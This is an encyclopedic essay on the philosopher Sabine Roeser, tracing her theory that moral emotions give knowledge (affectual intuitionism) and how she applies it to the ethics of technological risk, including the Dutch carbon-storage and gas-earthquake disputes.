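# Sabine Roeser: from moral intuitionism to the ethics of technological risk

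## Education, doctoral thesis and theory of moral intuition, 1990–2011

Sabine Roeser is a German-born philosopher who works on moral knowledge, emotion and the ethics of technological risk. She is professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where she has worked since 2001. Her central claim is that emotions such as sympathy, guilt and indignation can give people knowledge of right and wrong, and her later writing on risky technologies builds on it. She developed the claim between 1998, when she began her doctorate, and 2011, when she published her first monograph.

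### From painting to metaethics

Roeser finished school in Germany in 1990 with mathematics and English as her main subjects, then moved to the Netherlands to study painting. TU Delft lists three degrees before the doctorate: a BA in painting from the Maastricht Academy of Fine Arts (1994), an MA in philosophy from the University of Amsterdam, cum laude (1997), and an MA in political science from the same university (1998). In philosophy she specialised in formal logic and philosophical anthropology, and in political science she worked partly on putting social-scientific theories into logical form. After this training in logic, she went on to argue that people cannot know what matters morally through reasoning alone.

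Roeser did her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam from 1998 to 2002, under the philosopher René van Woudenberg. She spent the spring of 1999 at the University of Notre Dame in the United States and the autumn of 2000 at the University of Reading in England, where Jonathan Dancy supervised her. Dancy is a leading defender of particularism, the view that people cannot derive the right moral verdict on a case from general principles.

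4TU.Ethics' *Sabine Roeser*, a first-person profile, gives the title of her thesis as *Ethical Intuitions and Emotions: A Philosophical Study*, as does transmediale's *Sabine Roeser*, a speaker's biography. TU Delft's 2024 news item, *Royal Honour for Sabine Roeser*, has "Feelings" instead of "Emotions". This is probably a translation error, and her own wording is the better guide. The difference matters because her theory depends on distinguishing emotions, which contain judgments, from bare feelings, which do not.

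The thesis belongs to metaethics. Ordinary moral argument is about whether, say, it is wrong to break a particular promise. Metaethics is the study of whether such claims can be true, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. The last question is hard because none of the familiar ways of knowing obviously applies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, we do not seem to perceive moral truths as we perceive a computer screen, understand them as we understand that all roosters are male, or feel them as we feel hungry.

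Rationalists hold that morality is objective and known by reason, while sentimentalists hold that it rests on feeling and is therefore not objective. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* traces the dispute back to the eighteenth century, when Richard Price opposed the sentimentalists Francis Hutcheson and David Hume. Price thought that a person who judges gratitude to be right understands something true about gratitude, rather than merely receiving an impression from it. He allowed that feelings may accompany this insight, but only as its effect. In his view, we approve of an act because we have already seen that it is right.

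Price held an early form of ethical intuitionism, the view that there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them without inferring them from other beliefs. His position includes moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone believes or feels. Roeser accepts both intuitionism and realism but disagrees with Price about the role he gave to feeling.

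### Affectual intuitionism

Rationalists and sentimentalists both assume that emotions are subjective. Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, explains how Roeser makes use of this. Rationalists hold that morality is objective, so they conclude that moral knowledge must come from reason. Sentimentalists hold that morality comes from emotion, so they conclude that it is subjective. Without the shared assumption, neither conclusion follows. One can then hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone feels and that people discover them through feeling.

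Roeser can drop it because she accepts the cognitive theory of emotions, according to which an emotion contains a judgment or perception about the world and so can be correct or mistaken. Fear of a snake includes the judgment that the snake is dangerous, so the fear is mistaken if the snake is harmless, whereas a headache cannot be mistaken. Roeser treats moral emotions as "felt value-judgments" of the same kind. Guilt contains the judgment that I have done wrong, and indignation the judgment that somebody else has. She then identifies these emotions with the intuitions that earlier intuitionists had attributed to reason. The result is affectual intuitionism, the theory that moral intuitions are typically emotions that are both felt and cognitive.

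Roeser holds that ethics is based on emotions in the sense that emotions are a fallible source of insight into what is right or wrong independently of them. She does not hold the stronger view that emotions make things right or wrong. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to critics, Roeser (2020) grants that emotions are subjective in that they are personal experiences and can mislead, but argues that they are objective in that they are attempts to grasp a truth.

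This is a smaller change to intuitionism than it sounds. The commitments Bedke finds typical of the school include a plurality of basic duties, moral facts that do not depend on attitudes, moral judgments that are beliefs, justification without inference, and knowledge through reason rather than the senses or sentiments. Roeser gives up only the last of these.

If emotions can be correct, they could be a source of moral knowledge, but it does not follow that they are necessary for it, since a person might reach the same truths by reason alone. In the version of the argument that Hayenhjelm reports, Roeser combines objectivity and necessity in one premise: "Emotions are objective: emotions are necessary for moral knowledge." The claim of necessity needs separate support, which Roeser looks for in neuroscience.

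Roeser drew on three philosophers in building her theory, including Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense. Reid held that reasoning has to start somewhere, that we rightly trust perception and memory without first proving them reliable, and that our moral sense deserves the same trust. He also insisted, against Hume, that moral approval includes a judgment as well as a feeling, which is close to Roeser's own view. Robert Audi, a prominent intuitionist, wrote in an endorsement of Roeser's *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011) that she often draws on Reid to good effect.

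Roeser took the idea that morality has no master principle from W. D. Ross, writing in 1930. Ross listed seven basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and avoiding harm to others. When they conflict, no formula settles the matter, so people have to use judgment. Ross also thought that people learn general duties by "intuitive induction", encountering them in particular cases before grasping the general truth. Roeser keeps that order of learning but leaves aside Ross's comparison of moral principles with mathematical axioms, which she thinks suits the rationalist version of intuitionism. She compares moral emotion with perception instead.

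Roeser is indebted to Dancy but thinks his particularism is incomplete. In the chapter *Particular Intuitions and Emotions* (2011), she finds his arguments against general principles "very attractive" and agrees that a judgment about one case can have its justification in itself. But she thinks particularism still needs an account of how people recognize which features of a case matter without relying on principles. Her account appeals to non-inferential intuitions and to the emotions that make people sensitive to context.

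In one of the simple situations in Hayenhjelm's commentary, an elderly woman cannot cross a road on her own. A passer-by sees the traffic and her hesitation, but the judgment that she ought to have help does not follow from any amount of such empirical knowledge. The passer-by then feels sympathy, which on Roeser's theory already contains the judgment that the woman's difficulty matters and calls for a response. This judgment is a basic belief because the passer-by has not deduced it from a rule about helping people in need, and it is knowledge if it is true and justified. Price would have put the understanding before the sympathy. A sentimentalist would deny that there is any fact beyond the sympathy for it to be correct about.

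The passer-by's sympathy may be misplaced, since the woman might be waiting for her daughter and not want to cross, which a simple question would reveal. Or the passer-by may have promised to be somewhere else in five minutes, so that fidelity conflicts with beneficence and only a judgment about this woman and this promise can settle what to do. Logic matters too, for instance in noticing that it would be inconsistent to walk past this woman after helping a similar stranger yesterday. In her reply to critics, Roeser treats empirical knowledge, logical reasoning and emotion as fallible capacities, each of which can be checked by means suited to it. Checking an emotion requires other emotions, as when shame corrects the irritation of someone in a hurry. After enough encounters like this, the passer-by will believe in general that one should help people in difficulty, and can say so without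 feeling much. Roeser takes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski the idea that moral judgments "thin" in this way, losing emotion as they become more abstract.

Roeser has more difficulty explaining emotions that persist without the matching belief. A driver who could not have avoided an accident may feel guilty for years while sincerely believing that he did nothing wrong. If guilt contains the belief that one has done wrong, the driver believes a contradiction. Many intuitionists now avoid this problem by treating an intuition as a seeming, which is not yet a belief. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and on Bedke's account a moral intuition can persist in the same way. Roeser cannot give this answer, because she identifies intuitions with basic moral beliefs. She does say that moral emotions "paradigmatically" carry belief unless something refutes it,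 so the guilty driver counts as an exception. Hayenhjelm regards the cognitive view of emotions as probably the least controversial part of the theory, and one awkward class of cases does not overturn it. These cases do mean that feeling a moral emotion and accepting its content are, at least sometimes, separate steps.

### From the thesis to the 2011 monograph

Roeser had the main idea early. In 2001, while still writing her thesis, she gave a talk titled *Cognitive Moral Emotions and Motivation* at a graduate conference. In 2005, according to the bibliography at philosophie.ch, she edited *Basic Belief and Basic Knowledge* with van Woudenberg and Ron Rood. The volume is about beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs, a topic any intuitionist has to address.

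Roeser published "Intuitionism, Moral Truth, and Tolerance" in the same year. People often suspect that anyone who believes in objective moral truth will be intolerant of those who disagree. Roeser argued against relativism in the article, and in a 2020 reply she refers readers to it for the longer argument. The reply defends both realism and humility. She argues that moral truth does not depend on us but that we can be wrong about it, so disagreement is a reason to listen to other people. She suggests that agreement can be worse than disagreement, since it may blind a group to a mistake shared by all its members.

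The theory's name appears in the title of a 2006 article, "A particularist epistemology: 'Affectual intuitionism'". The word "particularist" links the theory to Dancy's side of the argument about principles.

By then psychologists had revived interest in intuition, but in a form that Roeser rejected. Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments come from automatic gut feelings, with reasoning only following afterward, and Joshua Greene's brain-imaging studies seemed to support this view. Roeser (2010), in *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks*, objected that ethical intuitions and emotions are not the same as spontaneous gut reactions. She needed this distinction because, if every flash of disgust were a moral intuition, prejudice would count as evidence under affectual intuitionism. Her examples in *Emotional Engineers* (2010) are emotions that take reflection and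 imagination, such as sympathy for the victims of a distant disaster or for a character in a novel. These are persuasive counterexamples to Haidt, but they do not help someone who has a quick, strong reaction tell whether it is an insight or a reflex. For that, Roeser relies on further reflection, including further emotion.

Roeser also edited *Reid on Ethics* (2010) and published *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* very soon afterwards. Palgrave Macmillan dates the hardcover to 30 November 2010, though the copyright year is 2011. The cover design includes some of her student paintings. The early chapters cover intuitionism, its varieties and the usual objections to it. Roeser then discusses particular judgments and, finally, affectual intuitionism. She argues that people need both intuitions and emotions to have objective moral knowledge.

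The publisher printed endorsements from Audi and from Robert C. Roberts, a philosopher of emotion at Baylor University whose work Roeser cites. Roberts called the view "excitingly attractive", and Audi used the word "provocative". These endorsements show that a specialist on each half of the theory thought it worth engaging with, though they are not independent reviews. Bruno Niederbacher reviewed the book in 2012. Roeser has since treated the book as the full statement of her intuitionism, and did not repeat the details in her 2018 book on risk.

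### The argument from brain damage

Roeser's chief evidence that moral knowledge requires emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described patients who kept their memory, abstract reasoning and IQ after a brain injury but could no longer manage their practical lives. Hayenhjelm notes that Roeser's argument from these cases appears in both of her monographs, and quotes a full statement of it from the later one. According to that statement, the patients can reason and make general moral judgments, but they have lost their emotions and cannot make particular moral judgments. They have also become rude and unable to decide what to do. Roeser cites sociopaths as further support.

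In that passage she mistakenly calls them "amygdala patients", and Hayenhjelm repeats the description. Damasio's patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, whereas the amygdala is a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The mistake does not undermine the argument. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues describe the ventromedial area as necessary for the normal generation of emotions, particularly social emotions.

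The claim that the patients have no emotions is a more serious problem. *When morality is hard to like*, a Scientific American article on this research, describes their behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers out of anger and contempt. The article attributes this to the injury impairing prosocial sentiments but sparing anger and frustration. This suits Roeser fairly well, since sympathy and guilt matter more to her theory than anger does, but she would have to restate the premise to say that the patients lack some emotions.

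The patients can also judge particular cases, at least hypothetical ones. Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. Their answers were abnormally "utilitarian", meaning that they were more willing than other people to endorse harming one person for the sake of a larger number. The standard example of such a dilemma is whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people.

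So emotion makes a difference to moral judgment. To conclude that it also contributes to moral knowledge, Roeser must add that the patients' answers are wrong. She can do so because she rejects utilitarianism as a master principle. A utilitarian will reply that the injury has removed a bias and that the patients now see the footbridge case more clearly than the rest of us. Brain data cannot settle who is right, and an argument that assumes utilitarianism is false is weaker than one that rests on neuroscience alone.

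Another possibility is that the patients know what is right but no longer care. On Roeser's theory an emotion is at once a judgment, a feeling and a motive, so an injury that removes the emotion removes both the motive and any insight the emotion carried. Rudeness or other bad behaviour after the injury therefore does not show which loss caused it. Hayenhjelm asks what "moral knowledge" means. It may be the practical know-how of reading a situation and responding to it, the ability to analyse a complex moral problem, or a body of moral truths that can be written down and taught. She finds that Damasio's cases clearly support the need for emotion in practical know-how, possibly support it in analysis, and give much weaker support for it in knowing moral truths. Roeser's own description of the patients is consistent with this, since people who can still make general moral judgments have kept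 some moral knowledge.

Roeser has a reply to this. If general moral beliefs are remnants of emotional experience, adults injured late in life could keep beliefs that they could never have formed without emotion, while people injured early should be much worse off. Mackenzie's *Emotions, reflection and moral agency* (2010) summarises findings that fit this prediction. Ventromedial damage leaves reasoning intact but badly impairs decisions, and in younger patients it also causes moral incompetence. This is the best evidence for Roeser among these studies, although "incompetence" again covers both knowing and acting.

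The philosopher Josh May (2020) takes the brain research to favour rationalism instead. The areas active in moral judgment also serve general tasks such as working out other people's intentions and weighing outcomes, and May counts the ventromedial cortex's processing of value as part of this reasoning. He thinks the entanglement of reason and emotion in the brain supports rationalism. Roeser agrees that they are entangled, having denied from the start that emotion and cognition are separate. But May thinks moral judgment depends on inference, while Roeser thinks basic moral judgments do not. Knowing which brain regions are active does not show whether a judgment was inferred from premises.

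Roeser has made both stronger and weaker claims about how far moral judgment depends on emotion. In *Emotional Engineers* she cites Damasio for the mild claim that people who lack emotional and narrative capacities "have difficulties making practical and moral judgments", but in the same article she calls emotions "a necessary source of moral reflection about risky technologies". In the 2018 passage she calls them "necessary for moral knowledge". In her 2020 reply she says that she has consistently argued for the importance of emotions "rather than necessity", and she accepts that some moral intuitions may be purely rational. Her description of her earlier position does not match the 2018 passage. The evidence from Damasio's patients supports the milder wording. It gives good reason to think that people who lose their social emotions judge and act worse in concrete situations, and some reason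 to think that a person who never had such emotions would not learn morality properly.

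## The turn to technological risk at Delft, 2001–2013

In May 2001, with her thesis still unfinished, Roeser saw an advertisement for an assistant professor of ethics and technology at Delft, aimed at people in search of an academic and social challenge. She started that September. She later said that she likes solving intellectual puzzles but wants them to bear on some problem in society, and a technical university offered many such problems. Experts and the public disagreed about nuclear energy and genetically modified food, and the experts often attributed this to the public being emotional. According to Roeser's theory of moral knowledge, affectual intuitionism, being emotional was no reason to discount what the public thought. Risk became the field in which she applied the theory.

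From 2005, personal grants from NWO, the Dutch Research Council, and from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences let Roeser spend most of her time on research. An NWO Vidi grant, which she still held in 2013, funded her own research group, including Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, a postdoctoral researcher on the ethics of risk communication, and Sofia Kaliarnta, a doctoral student who studied how IVF patients support each other in online forums. In her own work on the Vidi project, Roeser sought a procedure for public decisions about risk that gives moral emotions an explicit role.

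### What laypeople mean by risk

Engineers commonly define risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by the harm it would do. If they measure harm in deaths, the result is an expected number of deaths per year. Analysts can then compare the risk of a dam with that of a power station, or weigh lives saved against money spent in a cost-benefit analysis.

The psychologist Paul Slovic began studying laypeople's views of risk in the 1970s, assuming they were mistaken wherever they departed from formal decision theory. He came to doubt this, as Roeser explains in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012). Laypeople's estimates of how many deaths an activity caused each year came close to the experts', but their judgments of how risky it was differed a good deal, so they seemed to mean something else by "risky". Slovic and his colleagues eventually listed 18 further considerations,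 including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they share in the benefits, what the alternatives are, and whether the harm would come all at once. *Ethical intuitions about risks* (Roeser 2007) quotes Slovic's conclusion that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes.

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave more weight to the error. Sunstein (2001) points out in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, that people get death tolls wrong too. In one study, Slovic told participants that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll from forty other causes. Participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. People could make these mistakes and still get the broad ranking right, but Roeser's word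 "close" somewhat overstates their accuracy.

On values, Sunstein conceded that it matters whether a risk is voluntary. He noted that US regulators had tried adding 7 per cent to the monetary value of the risk from arsenic to allow for involuntary and uncontrollable exposure. But he still thought sensible policy would generally follow the statistics and the experts.

An invented example shows what the standard definition leaves out. Suppose a mountain sport kills one participant every year, while a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people in the neighbouring town. The expected deaths per year are 1 × 1 = 1 for the sport and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for the plant, so by the standard definition the risks are equal. But the participants chose their sport and enjoy it, while the townspeople may never have agreed to the plant, and its profits may go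 to shareholders who live far away. The timing of the deaths also differs, since over ten years the sport kills ten people, while the plant has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody.

Roeser thinks a rare catastrophe can be morally worse than a steady toll with the same expected number of deaths. People have repeated chances to reduce a steady toll, such as road deaths, whereas a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop and may harm people for generations. In the townspeople's case, she would say that indignation alerts us to the lack of consent and sympathy alerts us to the unfair distribution.

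A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the calculation can include consent and fairness, as with arsenic. An official could work through Slovic's list without feeling anything, but could not learn from it how much each item should count in a particular case. Suppose two-thirds of the townspeople voted for the plant because it offered jobs. No fixed percentage can settle whether their vote amounts to consent on behalf of the other third. Roeser holds that judgments like this depend on context and that making them well takes emotion. The claim about context is easy to accept, but the claim about emotion is only as strong as her general argument that moral judgment needs emotion.

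### Dual process theory

Slovic and other psychologists later found that feelings such as dread strongly influence how laypeople perceive risk. If emotions are irrational, the richer understanding that Slovic had earlier found in laypeople may be mostly bias, and he himself wrote that "risk as feeling" needs correction by "risk as analysis". Roeser responds that laypeople notice the ethical side of risk because they are emotional about it. Slovic's surveys do not test this causal hypothesis. A test would have to find out whether people pay less attention to fairness when they feel less emotion.

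She blames the puzzle on dual process theory, the psychological model that divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional, and it provides rules of thumb that usually work. System 2 is slow, analytical and more reliable. Psychologists who use the model to study risk generally assign emotion to System 1, so System 2 has to check it.

In *Uncertainty, risk and moral emotions*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser argues that this picture encourages two opposite mistakes in government. Officials who trust only System 2 ignore the public's emotions, which she calls the technocratic pitfall. Others think that emotions are irrational but that a democracy has to obey them, so they give in without discussion, which she calls the populist pitfall. Her example of the second is Germany, which she says decided "without any public debate" to give up nuclear power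 after the Fukushima accident of 2011. This is unfair, because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades and had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002.

Roeser objects to dual-process theory on the grounds that moral emotions have features of both systems and so belong to neither. Compassion for the people who will live near our nuclear waste in a thousand years is felt, as System 1 reactions are, but it also requires learning some facts and imagining lives very different from one's own, which is slow and reflective work.

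The objection counts more against the usual description of the two systems than against the idea that there are two. According to *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of teaching notes, such theories claim only that moral abilities involve at least two processes, which respond to partly different conditions and can produce conflicting judgments about the same case. This definition doesn't tie emotion to either process, so a dual process theorist could assign reflective compassion to the slow system and keep the theory. Roeser could accept this, since her argument requires only that we have no reason to distrust a judgment merely because it is emotional.

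Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene had applied this way of thinking to morality. Roeser answered Haidt with her distinction between moral emotions and gut reactions, but Greene's work challenged her view of risk more directly. He reported that people use more "rational" parts of the brain when they make utilitarian judgments, which add up costs and benefits, and more emotional parts when they make deontological ones, which put respect for persons first. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer inferred that utilitarian judgments are superior, because reason is a better source than emotion, and this would imply that cost-benefit analysis is superior too.

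Roeser accepts the brain findings but draws the opposite conclusion. If we need emotion to see that we should not sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, then cost-benefit analysis is flawed because it excludes emotion. As with Damasio's patients, brain data cannot settle which conclusion is right.

### Fear and probability

Sunstein's best argument against Roeser, in *Probability Neglect* (2002), is that when people are very afraid they think about the worst outcome and hardly at all about how likely it is. This argument does not depend on dual process theory. Sunstein grants that emotional reactions to risk usually involve thinking, and that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard.

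He relies especially on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid an imagined bad outcome. When the outcome was a 20-dollar penalty, the median answer was 1 dollar for a 1 per cent chance and 18 dollars for a 99 per cent chance, roughly in line with the expected loss. When the outcome was a painful but harmless electric shock, the probability made far less difference. The payments were hypothetical, but if people react to technology in the same way, a frightened public will demand expensive protection from unlikely dangers. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, say that this already happens in politics as well as in private life.

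Roeser's answer is to keep emotion out of quantitative questions about risk but to use it in moral ones. In *The right to lead a flourishing life*, an interview with the university newspaper Delta, she said that how many nuclear plants have had meltdowns is a quantitative question and that "Emotions shouldn't play a part here." Whether nuclear power is worth the risk is a moral question, which does need emotion. The interview is undated, but it gives her age as 35 and she left school in 1990, so it probably comes from between 2005 and 2007. Roeser made the same distinction in 2007, when she conceded that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk and defended them only as a guide to its acceptability. In the slides for a later talk, Roeser (2019) writes that science and statistics should inform moral emotions to prevent probability neglect, which is Sunstein's term, and that moral emotions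 should inform decisions to prevent "complexity neglect", which is her own.

This works only if people's emotions respond to the figures. Suppose the engineers at the hypothetical chemical plant reduce the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The expected deaths fall from one a year to one in a thousand years, which surely bears on whether the plant is acceptable. If the townspeople dread it as much as before, their dread is misleading them about the moral question as well as the numerical one. The shock experiment suggests that dread often stays the same when the probability falls.

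Roeser concedes that fear and disgust are harder to defend than sympathy or indignation, because they can rest on wrong facts and can persist after those facts are corrected, as fear of flying does. She proposes presenting information in an emotionally accessible way, for instance by drawing attention to a technology's benefits when people have fixed on a small risk. She adds that fear can also come from knowledge. In one survey, scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, which they presumably understood better.

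Sunstein's own review of the evidence gives Roeser stronger support. He reports that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart even when emotion plays little part. In one study, they would pay about the same premium to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million, so taking emotion out of the debate would not cure probability neglect. He also allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities, as often happens with new technologies. The shock experiment still shows that strong feeling makes the neglect worse, so fear alone is a poor guide to how much caution a risk deserves. The argument has less force against indignation at a lack of consent, because whether anyone asked the townspeople does not depend on how likely the accident is.

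In *Moral heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) also challenges the moral side of Roeser's division, arguing that moral intuitions can be rules of thumb too and that we should not treat them as fixed points. Such rules work well for the cases that produced them but go wrong when people apply them everywhere. Roeser agrees that moral intuitions are fallible, but she and Sunstein disagree about how to correct them. Sunstein wants coherence among our judgments at every level of generality, while Roeser also looks to further emotions, such as compassion for people we had not considered.

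### Edited books and two chairs

Sunstein applied this argument to risk in *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (2010), the opening chapter of *Emotions and Risky Technologies*, which Roeser edited. She called the first part of the fourteen-chapter book "Emotions as Distortions about Risk" and the last "Emotions as a Guide to Acceptable Risk". The second chapter, by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, is titled "Here's How I Feel: Don't Trust Your Feelings!" Slovic also contributed, as did Robert C. Roberts, whose theory of emotion is close to Roeser's. Roeser had edited *The Ethics of Technological Risk* with Lotte Asveld in 2009, and in 2012 she edited the *Handbook of Risk Theory* with Rafaela Hillerbrand, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson. The handbook covers decision theory and risk perception as well as ethics, so Roeser's chapter on emotion appears alongside the formal methods she was criticising.

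From September 2010 to August 2013 Roeser was also a part-time professor at the University of Twente, where she held a chair on behalf of the Socrates Foundation. In 2012 TU Delft made her a full professor through an Antoni van Leeuwenhoek professorship, a personal chair that lets talented younger researchers become professors without immediately taking on heavy management duties. She left Twente at the end of her three-year term to concentrate on Delft.

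In her inaugural lecture at Delft on 8 February 2013, Roeser discussed examples from energy, health and architecture. The health example came from a 2011 article with Nihlén Fahlquist about advice on feeding babies. They argued that breastfeeding campaigns rely on average health benefits and pay too little attention to mothers who try to breastfeed but cannot, and that professionals tend to play down these mothers' pain and guilt. The example suits her approach well, since advice based on a correct average can still be bad for a particular mother.

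The architecture example is weaker. Roeser proposed treating ugliness as a risk that a building imposes on its users and on later generations, and thought it probably no coincidence that troubled neighbourhoods often consist of massive functionalist blocks. But poverty could explain the troubles instead, since people with little money live where housing is cheap and, as Roeser herself noted, those who can afford to leave do so.

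### Barendrecht and Loppersum

TU Delft's press announcement for the lecture, *Choosing new technology?* (2013), connected it with two Dutch disputes. One was over a plan to store carbon dioxide under Barendrecht, a town near Rotterdam, and the other over earthquakes caused by gas extraction around Loppersum, in the northern province of Groningen. Roeser mentioned Barendrecht only in passing in the written lecture, but she had been using the case for some time. VPRO's *Angst voor technologie* (2010), a radio programme on fear of technology in which she took part, also covered it.

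Carbon storage keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by pumping it underground. In Roeser's account, experts fell into the technocratic pitfall when they told worried residents of Barendrecht that there was no risk and dismissed their concerns as emotional. Opposition grew so strong that the government dropped the Barendrecht plan and turned to Groningen, where far fewer people live. People there asked why they should accept something that others had refused. Politicians then fell into the populist pitfall by giving up for lack of "social support" before any real debate had begun.

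The question from Groningen was about fairness, and an estimate of the chance of a leak could not have answered it, so to that extent the case supports Roeser. It does not show that her alternative would have worked, since both communities might have listened to everything, felt fully respected and still said no. Roeser may be right that it is "reasonable to assume" that people will give and take more if others take them seriously, but nobody tried this approach in either place.

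On 28 January 2013 a couple of hundred residents, some of them in hard hats, met Minister Kamp of Economic Affairs in Loppersum. Research by NAM, the company extracting gas there, had shown that extraction could lead to more powerful earthquakes. *Choosing new technology?* reports that Roeser advised the minister to take the residents' emotions seriously as well as the cost-benefit analysis and the finances. She said that a public outcry can indicate an unjust distribution of risks, and that anger can reveal a violation of people's autonomy.

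At Barendrecht the public feared a risk that the experts thought negligible, which is the situation Sunstein worries about. But at Loppersum the company's own research supported the fear, so nobody could accuse the residents of neglecting probabilities. Loppersum is better evidence for Roeser's other claim, that agreement on the figures does not settle what is acceptable. The minister and the residents could have accepted the same forecast and still disagreed about whether people in Loppersum should live with earthquakes so that the rest of the country could have gas.

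### Advice to government

By the time of the lecture, Roeser was already advising the Dutch government. *Maatschappelijke Impact & Publieke Bijdragen*, a TU Delft page on the public work of its philosophers, lists her as a member of COGEM, the committee that advises the government on genetic modification, from 2009 to 2017. She belonged to its subcommittee on ethical and social aspects. In 2011–2012 she was in a group advising the ministry of infrastructure and the environment on new risks. From 2011 to 2018 she sat on the advisory board of COVRA/OPERA, which works on nuclear waste disposal, a subject to which her concern for future generations is relevant.

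These appointments show that public bodies wanted an ethicist's advice on risk. They are not evidence that the bodies adopted her view of emotion, since a committee can appoint a philosopher without changing how it calculates risk. By 2024, TU Delft also listed her appointments to an advisory group of the Health Council and to the nuclear energy committee of the Council for the Environment and Infrastructure.

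## The 2018 book on risk and emotion, and its critics

By 2013 Roeser had a theory of moral emotion and an explanation of what had gone wrong at Barendrecht, but only the outline of a better procedure. She developed the procedure over the next few years, largely with colleagues, and presented it in her second monograph, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). In the book's three parts, she criticises existing ways of deciding about risk, defends a theory of risk emotions, and describes emotional deliberation, her procedure for bringing the emotions of experts and the public into risk decisions.

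### Work with other researchers

Several of the joint projects were about nuclear energy. In *The ethics of nuclear power* (2012), Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel described introducing nuclear energy as a continuing social experiment whose moral acceptability society has to keep reassessing. Taebi and Roeser then edited *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* (2015), a Cambridge volume on risk, justice and democracy after Fukushima. Roeser also edited *Emotion and Value* (2014) with the philosopher Cain Todd.

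From July 2015 to the end of 2020, Roeser worked with the environmental psychologist Linda Steg and her group at Groningen. The University of Groningen's *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development* (2019) gives the project's title as "Developing socially responsible innovations: The role of values and moral emotions". NWO funded it, and Steffen Steinert and Nicole Huijts worked on it with her. According to the University of Groningen, the team wanted to write guidelines for innovations that are both acceptable to the public and ethically justifiable. An innovation can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. A psychologist can find out which emotions lead people to resist a wind farm, but a company could use the same findings to win support for one that people had good reason to resist. Whether their resistance is justified is an ethical question, so the project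 combined psychology with ethics.

Before the book, Roeser set out emotional deliberation most fully in *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, an article written with her Delft colleague Udo Pesch. Roeser and Pesch (2016) begin by criticizing how governments already consult the public.

### Technocrats, populists and participation

The book returns to the technocratic and populist pitfalls. *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm 2020) summarises Roeser's objection that technocrats, who leave risk to experts and their figures, are undemocratic and neglect values such as fairness, autonomy and equality.

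Roeser has described populism in two ways. In her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, populist officials give in to public emotion. In *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, the slides for a later talk (Roeser 2019), they use emotions to create support for a risky technology. A government that gives up nuclear power because voters are frightened would be populist in the first sense, and one that promotes it with pictures of happy children would be populist in the second. Her objection applies to both, since neither asks whether the emotion is justified.

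Participatory approaches involve the public in decisions through citizens' juries, focus groups or consensus conferences. In Nyholm's summary, Roeser thinks defenders of these approaches regard experts and laypeople as equally biased and treat values as arbitrary. With Pesch, she also objects that members of the public are welcome to take part but are expected to argue like experts. They trace this expectation to theories of deliberative democracy, according to which democratic decisions should result from citizens exchanging reasons. Deliberative theorists often picture those citizens as detached from their own needs and feelings. People without training in that style of argument, for instance in working-class communities, are then at a disadvantage.

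The complaint about style is the stronger one. Someone can organise a citizens' jury without being a relativist about science or values, but may still tell an angry participant to calm down and stick to the facts. Roeser and Pesch accept that organisers may exclude emotion unintentionally and that existing methods already include several of the steps Roeser and Pesch recommend. Their new recommendation is that organisers ask what participants are angry about.

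### Seeing a colour and feeling indignation

The instruction makes sense only if there is something to learn from the anger. The book relies on affectual intuitionism to support this idea. Roeser explains in five steps how an emotion can amount to knowledge, comparing it with colour vision and using tomatoes and indignation as examples.

| Step | Seeing a colour | Feeling a moral emotion |
|---|---|---|
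| 1. Capacity | People can see colours. | People can feel moral emotions. |
| 2. Experience | Someone sees a red tomato. | Someone feels indignant at a decision. |
| 3. Belief, unless something refutes it | The tomato is red. | The decision is wrong. |
| 4. Test | The belief is true and justified, and meets any further conditions for knowledge. | The same. |
| 5. Result | Knowledge of a colour | Moral knowledge |

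The comparison shows how an emotion could give someone moral knowledge, but it does not show that emotions are the only source of it. A person born blind can learn from other people that tomatoes are red. Similarly, an official who feels no indignation might learn from residents that a plan is unfair to them.

Roeser's main argument is meant to close this gap. Its premises are that reason is objective, that emotions are objective and necessary for moral knowledge, and that ethics is objective. She concludes that ethical insight is based on emotion. This conclusion depends on the claim that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge.

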